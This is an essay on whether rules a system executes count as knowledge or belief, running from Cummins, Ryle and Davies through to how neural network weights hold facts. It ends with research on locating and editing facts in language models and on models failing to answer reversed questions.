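A more awkward objection is that if CHESS runs on a general-purpose computer, the queen rule is probably written down in a program file on the disk. Cummins answers that this file is a database for the interpreter, the separate program that reads and carries out the instructions of CHESS one at a time. The file therefore represents the rule to the interpreter and not to CHESS. An engineer could also build CHESS directly into circuitry, with no such file.

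Pylyshyn, by contrast, cites interpreted code as a clear case of a machine that follows a rule in the strong sense, because the rule is physically present and the machine reads it while it works. Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different systems. If we count the interpreter as part of CHESS, the system contains a readable structure that corresponds to the rule; otherwise it contains none. So whether the information about the queen is inexplicit depends partly on where we draw the boundary of the system.

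Counting the interpreter and the program file as part of the system does not change whether it believes the queen rule. When the interpreter reaches that rule, it compares one stored value with another and calls a routine, as it would for a line in a payroll program. It draws no conclusions about chess, so even the larger system does not use the rule as a premise. The version built in circuitry supports the same conclusion. It would make the same moves from the same records of the game, and it would be strange if it lacked a belief that the other version had only because of a file that CHESS can't open.

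### Why a system cannot look up every rule

Dennett credited Ryle with the argument that some rules must work without anyone consulting them, but Carroll had published a version of it in 1895. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It won't yet accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. It asks Achilles to write down a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. It accepts this too, then asks for another, that if all three are true, the conclusion is true. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise expects several million more steps.

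Achilles keeps turning a rule of inference into one more premise, and no number of premises will make the Tortoise draw a conclusion. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, applied the puzzle to intelligent action. In his example, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent may memorise them all, recite them on demand and still play stupidly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others doesn't solve the problem, because he would have to know how to apply that one too. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to perform an operation rather than having an extra piece of information.

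FIXIT would face the same regress. If (R) is in memory, FIXIT needs an instruction for applying stored rules. If it had to look that instruction up before following it, it would need another instruction for doing so, and it would never get to the plug. Every machine that follows rules must therefore execute at least one rule without first looking it up.

That is all the argument proves, however. A system might need only one fixed instruction for applying stored rules, with everything else it knows about appliances or chess held in memory. The regress doesn't establish how much of a given system's skill depends on rules that are executed but not represented, so it gives little support to Cummins's complaint that cognitive science had neglected something ubiquitous.

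Ryle's view also supports Cummins's only in part. Ryle was attacking the doctrine that every intelligent act needs a prior act of considering propositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* cautions that restating the dispute in terms of mental representations begs the question against him. He also dismissed as a "shuffle" the suggestion that a skilful but untheoretical player knows tactical maxims "implicitly". Cummins partly avoids this charge because he doesn't call the information knowledge. But he does say that the system has something in it that one could state as a proposition, and Ryle would presumably have asked what this adds to a description of how the system plays.

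Tanney (2009), in *Ryle’s Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, also questions whether a built-in process follows a rule at all. In 1975, Jerry Fodor tried to stop the regress by arguing that a computer has to translate its programming language into machine language but doesn't have to translate machine language, because engineers have built it to respond to each formula in the right way. Tanney objects that this confuses rules with causes. If a recipe calls for a tablespoon of milk, a cook who pours in a cupful has made a mistake, whereas nothing can break a causal law.

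Cummins uses the programmer's intention as the standard for whether a designed machine has executed an instruction. If a faulty chip makes CHESS move a rook when its instruction calls for the queen, we can therefore say that it failed to execute the instruction. This standard is harder to apply to brains, which have no programmer.

### What defenders of an inner code concede

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor answered Dennett's chess example in 1987 by distinguishing representations from the rules for manipulating them. He accepted that some rules must be built in, and held that the rules may be implicit in how the system operates. A rule needs an explicit representation only if consulting it helps cause the behavior. The chess program represents positions but never consults a rule about its queen, so Fodor's theory does not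 require it to represent one.

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same argument in 1988 against supporters of neural networks, many of whom assumed that a symbolic theory of mind needs explicit rules. They replied that a symbolic machine cannot have all its functions in an explicit program, so engineers must wire some in. Engineers can even hard-wire the entire program if the machine does not need to modify or examine it. But the data structures, the symbols that the machine writes and transforms, must be explicit. For example, a symbolic program that analyses English sentences must explicitly represent the structure of each sentence, but it need not represent the grammar it uses.

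Cummins and his opponents agree on this point about how machines can work. A neural network's lack of stored rules is therefore not enough to show that it differs from a symbolic machine, and one would have to look at what happens to its data.

### Programs that rewrite or compile their rules

Fodor and Pylyshyn make an exception for programs that examine or modify themselves, and so does Cummins. He writes in a footnote that if we want a system to alter its own productions, they must be represented rules and not instructions. This sounds right, but a system can be able to alter a rule without believing it.

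Suppose we add a routine to CHESS that deletes one line of its program at a time, plays 200 games and keeps the change if CHESS wins more often. CHESS wins 80 games with the queen rule and 110 without it, so the routine leaves the rule out. The routine has read the rule as data and removed it because of evidence, but it would treat a line about castling or the color of the screen the same way. It never uses the thought that the queen should come out early. It does something like weighing evidence about the rule, although the rule isn't available to it as a premise. A routine that worked out *why* the rule loses games, by inferring from it that the queen will be exposed to attack by knights, would have a much better claim to represent the rule's content.

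A program can even change its policy without reading the rule. Suppose "early" means "before move 8", the number 8 is stored in memory, and CHESS subtracts one from it after every loss. After seven losses the number is 1, and the instruction never applies again. Experience has changed what the program does, although its data contain only a number. Training a neural network also changes numbers in response to errors, so learning probably does not always require a system to represent what it revises.

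Compilation raises the opposite problem. A compiler translates stored text into instructions that the machine executes directly. Suppose FIXIT has (R) in memory, and an engineer compiles (R) into the program and erases the stored copy. FIXIT goes on checking plugs, probably faster. For Cummins, it has lost some knowledge, because knowledge that becomes part of the executed program "ceases to be knowledge". FIXIT can no longer list (R) among its reasons or withdraw it when somebody reports that the plug is fine. Many people will still find Cummins's conclusion odd, because FIXIT does its job as well as before. If the engineer had kept the stored copy, FIXIT would both represent the rule and execute it.

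Human experts may be in either position. Cummins suggests that they have turned (B) into (R), but he offers no experiments. *Consciousness, Context, and Know How* cites psychological work in which experts, even in physics, have great difficulty stating what they know. In another example, people choose from a tray of identical objects. Their handedness best predicts their choice, but they rarely mention it and may say that the object looked newer. Such findings count against the idea that people consciously consult the rules behind their behavior, but a rule could still be stored in memory and be inaccessible to introspection.

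Pylyshyn proposes testing, without relying on introspection, whether a behavior changes rationally when the person's other beliefs change. For example, he would not have traveled to the conference where he was speaking if someone had convinced him it was cancelled. But red and yellow look orange together regardless of what a person believes about color mixing. When a regularity does not change with beliefs, he says, we may be able to explain it without supposing that the system represents a rule.

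The test gives useful but incomplete results when applied to FIXIT. If FIXIT is told that the toaster's power light is on, a version that reasons from (B) can infer that the toaster has power and leave the plug alone. A version that executes (R) will check the plug anyway. So will a version with (R) in memory, unless it also has instructions for weighing (R) against other information. The test therefore shows how a system uses a rule, but only indirectly whether it stores one.

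The role of use is especially clear in the programming language Prolog, which, Pylyshyn notes, does not distinguish rules from assertions. A programmer can write (B) as a single line, roughly "X won't start if X is unplugged". If we tell the system that the toaster is unplugged, it can use the line as a premise and conclude that the toaster won't start. If we ask whether the toaster will fail to start, the same line makes the system check whether the toaster is unplugged, much as (R) would. We therefore can't tell from the line alone whether it is a belief or an instruction.

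This is less of a problem for Cummins than it may seem, because he says that whether information is explicit depends both on which representations exist at run time and on how the system uses them. The Prolog system can use the line as a premise, but CHESS cannot use its queen rule that way. His distinction has clear cases on each side, even though one program can carry the same rule both explicitly and inexplicitly.

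### Not even tacit belief

Cummins's main point is that whatever physical facts enable a system to execute a rule also carry information that we could express as a proposition. For CHESS, the proposition is that the queen should come out early. He thinks explanations in cognitive science rest on this kind of information, because what a system knows can affect its behavior only through the instructions it executes. FIXIT could store facts about 500 appliances, but it would do nothing with them without instructions for using them.

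This version of CHESS supports Cummins's argument better than the one whose opponents draw out the queen. The programmer wrote the rule as advice about how to play, so it makes sense to call it bad advice, and it directly explains the early queen moves. But it was the programmer, not the system, who believed the advice. Cummins concludes that such information in the system "doesn't function anything like knowledge or belief, even tacit knowledge or belief".

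He gives no separate argument for "even tacit", and other philosophers require less for tacit knowledge. But the zebra example may show what he had in mind. Someone who has never thought about whether wild zebras wear overcoats can answer as soon as someone asks. She can then use the answer to infer that a zebra in an overcoat has probably escaped from a circus, and she would give it up if she kept meeting zebras in overcoats on the savannah. CHESS can do none of this with its rule about the queen, however many games it plays.

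## Theoretical arguments: what kind of information weights carry

CHESS executes its queen rule without looking anything up, and a trained neural network seems to use everything it has learned in the same way. The psychologist David Rumelhart, a leading figure in the 1980s revival of neural networks, made this a general claim in *The Architecture of Mind* (1989). Conventional computers, he wrote, keep their knowledge in the states of certain units. In his networks, the states of the units hold information only very briefly, and long-term storage is in the connections. He concluded that "almost all knowledge is implicit in the structure of the device". The knowledge is part of the processor and directly determines what the processor does, so no separate processor reads and interprets it.

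Rumelhart presented this as a working assumption of connectionism, the approach that models minds with neural networks, and did not say what he meant by "implicit". He can't have meant it in Dennett's sense, because the network has no stored sentences for the knowledge to follow from. Cummins's kinds of inexplicit information are better candidates for what he meant.

### Finding a category for weights

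Control-implicit information fits neural networks worst. The circuit tester had information about the supply when it reached the capacitor step, because a bad supply would normally have sent it to a different step. But in a simple network, every input passes through all the layers in the same order. If 30% of the photographs that enter such a network show cats, then 30% of those that reach layer 20 show cats, so reaching layer 20 carries no information about the picture. Some large language models send different tokens through different blocks of weights, so in those models the route can carry some information.

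Domain-implicit information is more common. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a vision network that labelled pictures of horses correctly by responding to a watermark, which all the horse pictures in its training set happened to have. Its weights carried information about horses only in combination with that training set. But something in the weights still made the network respond to the watermark, and we can ask what kind of information that was.

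The best remaining candidate is the executed rule, and a very small network is enough to test the idea. Suppose its input is a pair of numbers, (1, 1) for the question where the Eiffel Tower is and (1, −1) for the same question about the Brandenburg Gate. It computes a score for each city and answers with the higher one:

Paris score = 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

Berlin score = 0.5*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂

For the tower, the scores are 1 for Paris and 0 for Berlin. For the gate, they are 0 for Paris and 1 for Berlin. The four weights carry both facts, and no weight belongs to only one of them.

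This small network executes its weights by multiplying every input by the same four numbers. It doesn't search for an entry on the Eiffel Tower, whereas FIXIT, which held its rule about plugs in memory, had to search for a rule that matched the situation. Any later layer would receive the scores but not the weights.

Weights also look more like a memory than the instructions of CHESS do, partly because they are learned. But a system can learn without representing what it learns. CHESS, for example, could change its queen rule by subtracting one from a number after every loss. Learning works differently on the symbolic view of the mind, as O'Brien and Opie describe it. On that view, evolution supplies the operations a mind executes, while learning consists of forming and confirming hypotheses, which the mind has to represent. If that were the only way to learn, whatever a network had learned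 would have to be a representation.

Weights also carry very specific content, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Fodor conceded that a machine must execute some rules without consulting them, but he meant rules for handling symbols. A network with a million specific facts built into its processing goes far beyond that concession. It still fits Cummins's category, since the queen rule is also advice about one particular thing.

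One can even edit the facts separately. To make the small network put the gate in Paris and leave the tower where it is, we can replace the weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 with 1, 0, 0 and 0. The Paris score is now just *x*₁, which is 1 for both landmarks, and the Berlin score is always 0. Every weight has changed, but both scores for the tower are the same as before. Being editable by somebody else doesn't show that the information is part of the system's memory, even though the edit looks like changing an entry in a database, because an engineer can also change one line of CHESS's program. It would be more telling if the network could make the edit itself, in response to evidence about the gate.

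Finally, most networks run on ordinary computers, where the weights are data that other software reads from a file. This raises the interpreter problem again, but it is less serious here. The program file of CHESS contained a line about the queen, while the weight file contains 0.5 and −0.5, which the software only multiplies and adds. Treating that software as part of the system would therefore not give the system a readable structure about Paris.

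So "executed rule" is the best of Cummins's labels for weights, but the label doesn't identify the rule. We know which rule CHESS executes because its programmer wrote it. Nobody wrote a trained network's rules, so we need another way to determine which rules, if any, it executes.

### Weights as both memory and machinery

O'Brien and Opie sorted the parts of a network into Dennett's categories as part of a theory that people are conscious of exactly what their brains represent explicitly. They count a stable pattern of activation as an explicit representation because it is a distinct physical state with a single content, and other networks read it, meaning that it affects what they do. In the small network, the scores (1, 0) would be such a pattern.

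Weights don't represent information explicitly, because their storage is *superpositional*, meaning each weight contributes to every pattern the network can produce. O'Brien and Opie say the weights carry information in a potentially explicit form, since the network will produce the right pattern when given the right input.

In a conventional computer, potentially explicit information has no effects until the machine writes it out, while the tacit information in its basic operations has effects all the time. In a network, the weights determine both what it can make explicit and how it operates. O'Brien and Opie conclude that the two categories coincide in a network, and that all the information in it is causally active whenever it responds to an input.

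This is right about the weights but seems wrong about the information. All four weights take part when the small network answers the question about the tower. But we could replace the information about the gate, changing every weight, without changing that answer, so the information about the gate was not affecting it.

Their claim that an activation pattern never has more than one content also looks doubtful for current language models. Budding notes that the same units in a network often take part in several decisions. For example, two units might carry "the answer is Paris" as (1, 1) and "the text is in French" as (1, −1). When both are true, the pattern is the sum, (2, 0). A later layer can detect Paris by adding the two numbers and French by subtracting the second from the first. Under Steiner's definition, a content is not explicit if it shares all its physical parts with another content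 at the same time, so neither would be explicit here.

That result seems too strict, because the later layer can use each content separately. The weights would still fail a more lenient test, because later layers do not take them as input. The best reason for treating activations and weights differently is therefore that other parts of the network can take the activations as input.

### Does explicitness depend on speed?

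Several critics thought O'Brien and Opie had paid too little attention to how a system uses its representations. In *What has consciousness to do with explicit representations and stable activation vectors?*, Schröder (1999) objected that explicitness depends on processing as well as structure. In *Neural activation, information, and phenomenal consciousness*, Velmans (1999) argued that unconscious representations can be explicit in a functional sense if they are well formed and have effects.

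David Kirsh had gone further in 1990. In a passage that Steiner quotes, he wrote that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed". Readers recognize the number 37 at once when they see the numeral, but most have to work it out from the phrase "the twelfth prime number". Kirsh proposed that a system must be able to read an explicit symbol in constant time, meaning within a fixed limit, and that symbols must be easy to identify and to separate from one another.

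Networks retrieve information quickly. A simple network with 30 layers takes 30 steps to answer any question that it can answer in one pass. Rumelhart made a related point about brains, that because neurons work in milliseconds, a mental process that takes about a second can involve only a hundred or so steps in a row. If speed were all that mattered, much of the information in weights would be explicit. Steiner attributes roughly this view to Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin, who look at how easily and in how many ways a system can use its information. But the facts in the small network's weights overlap completely, so they fail Kirsh's requirement that symbols be easy to separate.

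Robert Hadley replied that the constant-time requirement is much too strict, because it would exclude nearly every sentence of a natural language. A 40-word sentence takes longer to read than a four-word one, and a reader may have to go back to work out what a pronoun refers to. Hadley also denied Kirsh's claim that our ordinary intuitions about explicitness are inconsistent, and offered definitions that preserve most of them. His objection to the constant-time requirement is a good one, because printed sentences are the clearest examples of explicit representation we have. A test that excludes most of them but rates weights highly for their speed is probably measuring something other than explicitness.

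Steiner thinks it measures whether a system *could* use some information, not whether the system is using that information now. Someone chopping onions can tell you immediately that Paris is in France, but it doesn't follow that anything in her brain was representing this while she chopped. *Explicitness with psychological ground* proposes a compromise that keeps a structural requirement but lets explicitness come in degrees.

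Whether information is explicit also depends on who is reading it. A coded message is hard for an outsider to read but explicit for its recipient, so the difficulty people have in interpreting weights does not show that the information in them is inexplicit. Budding distinguishes knowledge that is tacit only because observers need special tools to find it from knowledge that nobody could describe even in principle. Even if researchers learned to read every fact off a network's weights, the network itself would still have no part that does so.

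Clark's point about variety of use matters more to belief than speed of access does. A model might instantly complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" but be unable to use the answer when someone asks which landmarks they could visit on a weekend in Paris. It would have quick access to the information without being able to use it as a premise.

### Does the information explain anything?

In 2007, William Ramsey raised a more basic doubt about what researchers mean when they say, as they often do, that weights tacitly represent facts. He argued that this adds nothing to saying that the network has certain dispositions, or tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. A glass is disposed to break when it falls on a stone floor, but nobody thinks it represents anything about floors. Similarly, saying that the small network tacitly represents the tower's location would just mean that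 it answers "Paris" when asked where the tower is.

Cummins can accept part of Ramsey's argument, because he doesn't call inexplicit information a representation. But he thinks that such information explains what systems do, and the argument is a problem for that claim too. If "the weights carry the information that the tower is in Paris" means only that the network tends to answer "Paris", it can't explain why the network gives that answer.

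Some connectionists had their own reasons for avoiding such explanations. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a standard view, due to Paul Smolensky, that a theory such as a grammar describes an idealised part of what a network does. On this view, the network's behaviour is not caused by explicit or tacit knowledge of the grammar. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" model, in which one system, or one aspect of a system, does embody that knowledge.

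In 2000, Daniel Haybron defended explaining a network's behavior by citing selected pieces of the information in it. He argued that spreading a fact over many weights does not undermine such explanations. Any problem would come from many facts sharing the same weights, and he thought the explanations could survive that too. The small network supports his view. Both facts depend on all four weights, but only the information about the tower affects the answer about the tower, so an explanation can cite that information and omit the rest.

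Ramsey could reply that the network can answer only two questions, so each piece of information is still just another name for one disposition. That seems right for such a small network, but it is less convincing for one that correctly answers 500 differently worded questions about the Eiffel Tower. If a single inner cause is responsible for all 500 answers, attributing the information to the network lets us predict that damaging that cause will spoil them all. Ramsey has a strong case if each answer has a separate cause, because the attribution then does little more than summarise the answers.

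### Davies's requirements for tacit knowledge

Martin Davies made this difference central to his account of tacit knowledge in 1990. As Budding explains, he wanted something stronger than behavior that conforms to a rule but weaker than an explicit representation of the rule. Conformity is too weak because the same behavior can fit several rules. In her example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and to the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. W. V. Quine had raised the same problem for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language, asking what makes it true that they know one grammar rather than another if several fit everything they say.

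Davies answers by looking at causes inside the system. To adapt Budding's illustration, suppose two networks have each learned to complete six prompts correctly. Three are about the Eiffel Tower, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to", and three are about the Brandenburg Gate.

Davies first requires *semantic description*, meaning that the inputs and outputs must represent something. Both networks meet it because their inputs and outputs are words. Cummins's rubber band does not, because being pulled and stretching don't represent anything.

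His main requirement is *causal systematicity*, which means that when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism must be responsible for all of them. In one of the two networks, all three Eiffel prompts activate the same inner unit, which produces "Paris", and the Gate prompts activate another, which produces "Berlin". The other network has memorised a list, so it has six inner units, one for each prompt. Disconnecting the Eiffel unit in the first network makes it get three prompts wrong, while disconnecting any one unit in the second makes it get only one wrong. Only the network with shared units has a structure that matches the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

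The remaining requirement, *syntactic structure*, concerns how inputs reach the shared cause, not grammar. Inputs with the same relevant meaning must share some physical property that makes the system process them in the same way. For example, one input unit could be active in every prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Without such a property, it would be hard to explain why differently worded prompts all activate the same inner unit.

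The version of CHESS with the instruction about early queen moves appears to meet all three requirements. Its inputs represent positions and its outputs represent moves. A single instruction causes the early queen moves in many kinds of position, and the positions that trigger it share a stored entry, EARLY. CHESS therefore has tacit knowledge of the rule in Davies's sense, or at least something with the same structure, since the rule is bad advice. Davies, unlike Cummins, doesn't ask whether CHESS can use the rule as a premise or test it against evidence. The version in which skilled opponents draw the queen out does not qualify, because no single mechanism in that program causes the queen's early moves.

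Davies thought that networks with distributed patterns of activation fail his requirement of syntactic structure because of what Smolensky called the dimension shift. A symbolic program uses the same symbol for coffee wherever it occurs, but in a distributed network the pattern for "coffee" may differ slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If no single pattern is present in both cases, nothing guarantees that the two patterns will engage the same inner cause, and for Davies the network cannot be causally systematic.

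*Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998) objects that this criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. This is odd because a trained network can often handle new wordings, while a table has no answer for a prompt that isn't in it. The paper proposes a modified criterion and suggests that an implicit rule might be psychologically real even if that single rule doesn't cause anything. Ramsey would presumably ask what such a rule explains.

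### Is it enough for word vectors to be close?

Budding accepts Davies's requirements of semantic description and causal systematicity but weakens his requirement of syntactic structure. Her argument concerns *transformers*, the networks behind most current language models. A transformer begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, called a vector or *embedding*. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. Budding therefore argues that inputs with similar meanings can have vectors that lie close together instead of sharing an identical property. In her view, this closeness is enough for the network to detect their similarity and process them through a shared mechanism.

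Closeness alone does not guarantee this. Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The Eiffel Tower has the vectors (10, 1) and (6, 3) in two different contexts, and the Brandenburg Gate has the vector (10, −1). The network outputs "Paris" if the second number is positive and "Berlin" if it is negative. The first Eiffel vector is closer to the Gate vector (a distance of 2) than to the other Eiffel vector (about 4.5), but the network's output is correct for all three because it depends only on the sign of the second number.

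Real vectors are much longer, but the same thing can happen. Budding mentions the idea behind word vectors, that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. By that measure, the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are quite similar, since people visit and photograph both. A network that grouped its inputs only by closeness might have trouble telling the two landmarks apart.

Davies's requirement was meant to ensure that inputs reach the shared cause because of something they have in common. In the example with two numbers, the inputs all have a positive second number, so they arguably satisfy his original requirement even though their complete patterns differ. But we would have to restrict what counts as a common property. Any three prompts share the property of being prompt 1, prompt 2 or prompt 3, so without a restriction even the memorised list would pass. Budding's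 weaker requirement still serves Davies's purpose if the inputs share a property that is much simpler than a list of them and that engages the shared cause. Closeness can be evidence that they share such a property, but it isn't enough by itself.

She may have conceded more to Davies than she needed to in one respect. In a standard transformer, the embedding layer gives a token the same vector wherever it occurs, and later layers add the influence of context. All prompts that contain "Eiffel Tower", spelled the same way, therefore share an identical property at the input. The dimension shift is still a problem for the later layers and for prompts that don't use the name. For example, a question about the tallest structure in the world in 1900 is also about the Eiffel Tower, but a network can connect it with the other prompts only by further processing.

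Budding's evidence that language models have shared causes comes from experiments in which researchers edited a fact in a model's weights and found that its answers to paraphrases usually changed too. She calls this evidence preliminary. She also leaves open whether tacit knowledge in this sense should be called "knowledge", since people can use their beliefs in more contexts than a rule that operates only when they form sentences.

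### What experiments would have to find

An edit that changes many answers together does not by itself prove that they had a common cause before the edit. Suppose an engineer adds one unit to the network with the memorised list. This unit responds to any mention of the Eiffel Tower and scores "Rome" high enough to outweigh "Paris". All three Eiffel answers now change together, but only because the edit created a shared cause. Disabling something already in the network would be a better test.

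Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a more general way to describe such tests in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They ask what it takes for a system to carry out a given computation over representations, and base their answer on *causal abstraction*. Roughly, a simple model is a correct abstraction of a complicated system if changing parts of the model has the same results as making the corresponding changes inside the system.

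For the landmark prompts, the simple model would have one intermediate step, which records the landmark the prompt is about. To test this model, a researcher could run the network on an Eiffel prompt and replace part of its activations with the corresponding activations from a Gate prompt. If that part records the landmark, the answer should change to "Berlin". Three prompts of each kind make nine pairs, and each pair can be tested in both directions, which gives 18 replacements to try. The test is informative only if replacing a small part of the inner layer is enough, because replacing the whole layer would change the answer even in the network with the memorised list.

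We can use philosophical argument to classify the possible results. If the network's answers to the differently worded prompts have a shared cause, and a simple property common to the prompts engages it, the network has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. If each answer has its own cause, the network only conforms to the facts. The weights would be inexplicit in both cases, since no other part of the network reads them. But we can't learn from argument which of these structures training produces, or whether the rest of the network can use the information as a premise. The answer could also differ from fact to fact. A model could easily have one shared cause for its answers about the Eiffel Tower, which its training text mentions in thousands of ways, and a memorised phrase for a village church mentioned twice.

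## Experiments that edit and measure weights

Researchers have to experiment on trained weights to learn whether a model has one cause for all its answers about a landmark or a separate cause for each. Many began by asking where a network stores a given fact, but even a memory with four weights doesn't store each fact in a separate place.

### A memory with two facts

Suppose a matrix of four weights turns a pair of numbers, the *key*, into another pair, the *value*. As in the earlier landmark network, the key is (1, 1) for the Eiffel Tower and (1, −1) for the Brandenburg Gate. The tower's key should produce (1, 0) and the gate's key (1, 1). The top row (*a*, *b*) must satisfy *a* + *b* = 1 and *a* − *b* = 1, so it is (1, 0). The bottom row (*c*, *d*) must satisfy *c* + *d* = 0 and *c* − *d* = 1, so it is (0.5, −0.5).

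If the tower's value changes to (0, 1) and the gate's does not change, the same calculation gives the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (1, 0). All four weights have changed again, but only one fact has, because the gate's key (1, −1) still produces (1, 1).

The original matrix is the sum of two others, one for each fact:

Tower: rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0)

Gate: rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5)

Both facts contribute to the top right weight of the original matrix, which is 0 because the tower contributes 0.5 and the gate contributes −0.5. Each fact corresponds to a definite part of the sum, but finding that part required knowing the keys. Someone who had only the four weights could split them into two matrices in infinitely many other ways.

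The edit added a matrix with the rows (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). This is a *rank-one* matrix, because all its rows are multiples of a single row, here (1, 1). Its effect on a key depends only on the sum of the key's two numbers. For the gate that sum is 0, so the edit has no effect there. But it would unintentionally shift the value of a third landmark with the key (1, 0) from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1).

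### Tracing and editing a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made edits of this kind in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Each layer has an *attention* module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward* module, which processes each token's vector separately. Both modules add their results to the token's vector, so it works as a running total.

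They used a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times, to choose where to edit. In the first run, they give the model the text "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which it predicts "Seattle", and record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

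Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward modules accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention modules for 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

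Tracing manipulates activations, so they needed another experiment to test the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one matrix in a feed-forward module as a memory like the one above. The key *k* is the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several contexts. To find the new value *v*, the method searches for an output vector that makes the model give the desired answer but hardly changes how it continues "The Space Needle is a". It then replaces the matrix *W* with

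*W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

Here *C* summarises the keys that the matrix usually receives, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. It directs the change away from those keys. In the two-fact memory, the formula produces exactly the edit worked out by hand.

They tested the method on 7,500 false statements, such as the claim that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, how often it did so for paraphrases, and how often it still gave the true answer a higher probability for similar, unedited subjects.

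| | New answer | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Rank-one editing | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning changed the target fact but also altered facts about similar subjects, which ROME mostly left intact. After the edit about Curie, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan the same field as before. The scoring was lenient, since an edit passed if the new answer was even slightly more probable than the true one. On average, though, the new answer was more probable by 97.9 percentage points for the edited statement and 62.7 for paraphrases.

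### Editing where tracing does not find the fact

These results seemed to show that researchers had found where the model stored its facts and had changed them there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. They traced each fact and edited it at nine layers.

Tracing results barely predicted how well edits worked, although edits should work best at the layers tracing identifies if it finds the stored fact. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, even though tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation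 in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues then changed the task to make it more like tracing. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer when its input was noisy. The last version showed the strongest relation to tracing, but tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success.

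One possible reason is that the layers add to a running total, so an edit at layer 15 can add more to the score for "Rome" than layer 5 adds for "Paris", without removing the old information. Hase and colleagues propose something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Training experiments fit that suggestion. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained some models without feed-forward modules, and these stored nearly as much per weight as models with them when training repeated each fact often enough. A transformer therefore doesn't need feed-forward modules to store facts, though they may be where standard models usually recall them.

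Tracing may still be right about activations. Its finding about the last token of the subject's name has held up, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. But a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was in the edited weights beforehand, or for Davies's shared inner cause.

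### Reversed and negated questions

An edit can hold when a prompt is paraphrased but fail when the question is reversed. Meng and colleagues noted that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so altering both takes two edits.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured how often this happens. For example, they edited a model to say that Paris is the capital of England, then asked it for the capital of England. After editing with a method called AlphaEdit, Llama 3 (8 billion weights) recalled 98.45% of the edited facts in the original direction and 0.88% in reverse. The reverse test is demanding because the model already has a good answer, London, which the edit does nothing to remove. But when the researchers supplied the new facts in the prompt instead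 of editing the weights, the same model answered 51.78% of the reversed questions correctly. So the model can often reverse a fact it reads in the prompt, but rarely one that an edit has put into its weights.

The two-fact memory has the same limitation. After the edit, the tower's key (1, 1) produces (0, 1). If we feed (0, 1) back in, we get (−0.5, 0), which isn't close to the tower's key. A mathematician could recover the key by inverting the matrix, so the four weights contain the information needed for the reverse question, but the network only multiplies forwards and has no means of inverting its own matrix.

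Something similar may be true of facts that models learn in ordinary training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones. But when the 13 models in the study could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Picking a name from a list may take only a weak association, but the result suggests that the models contained the link between the two names and often failed to retrieve it when asked the reversed question. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes whether a fact is available in a model from whether it can be reached from a particular question.

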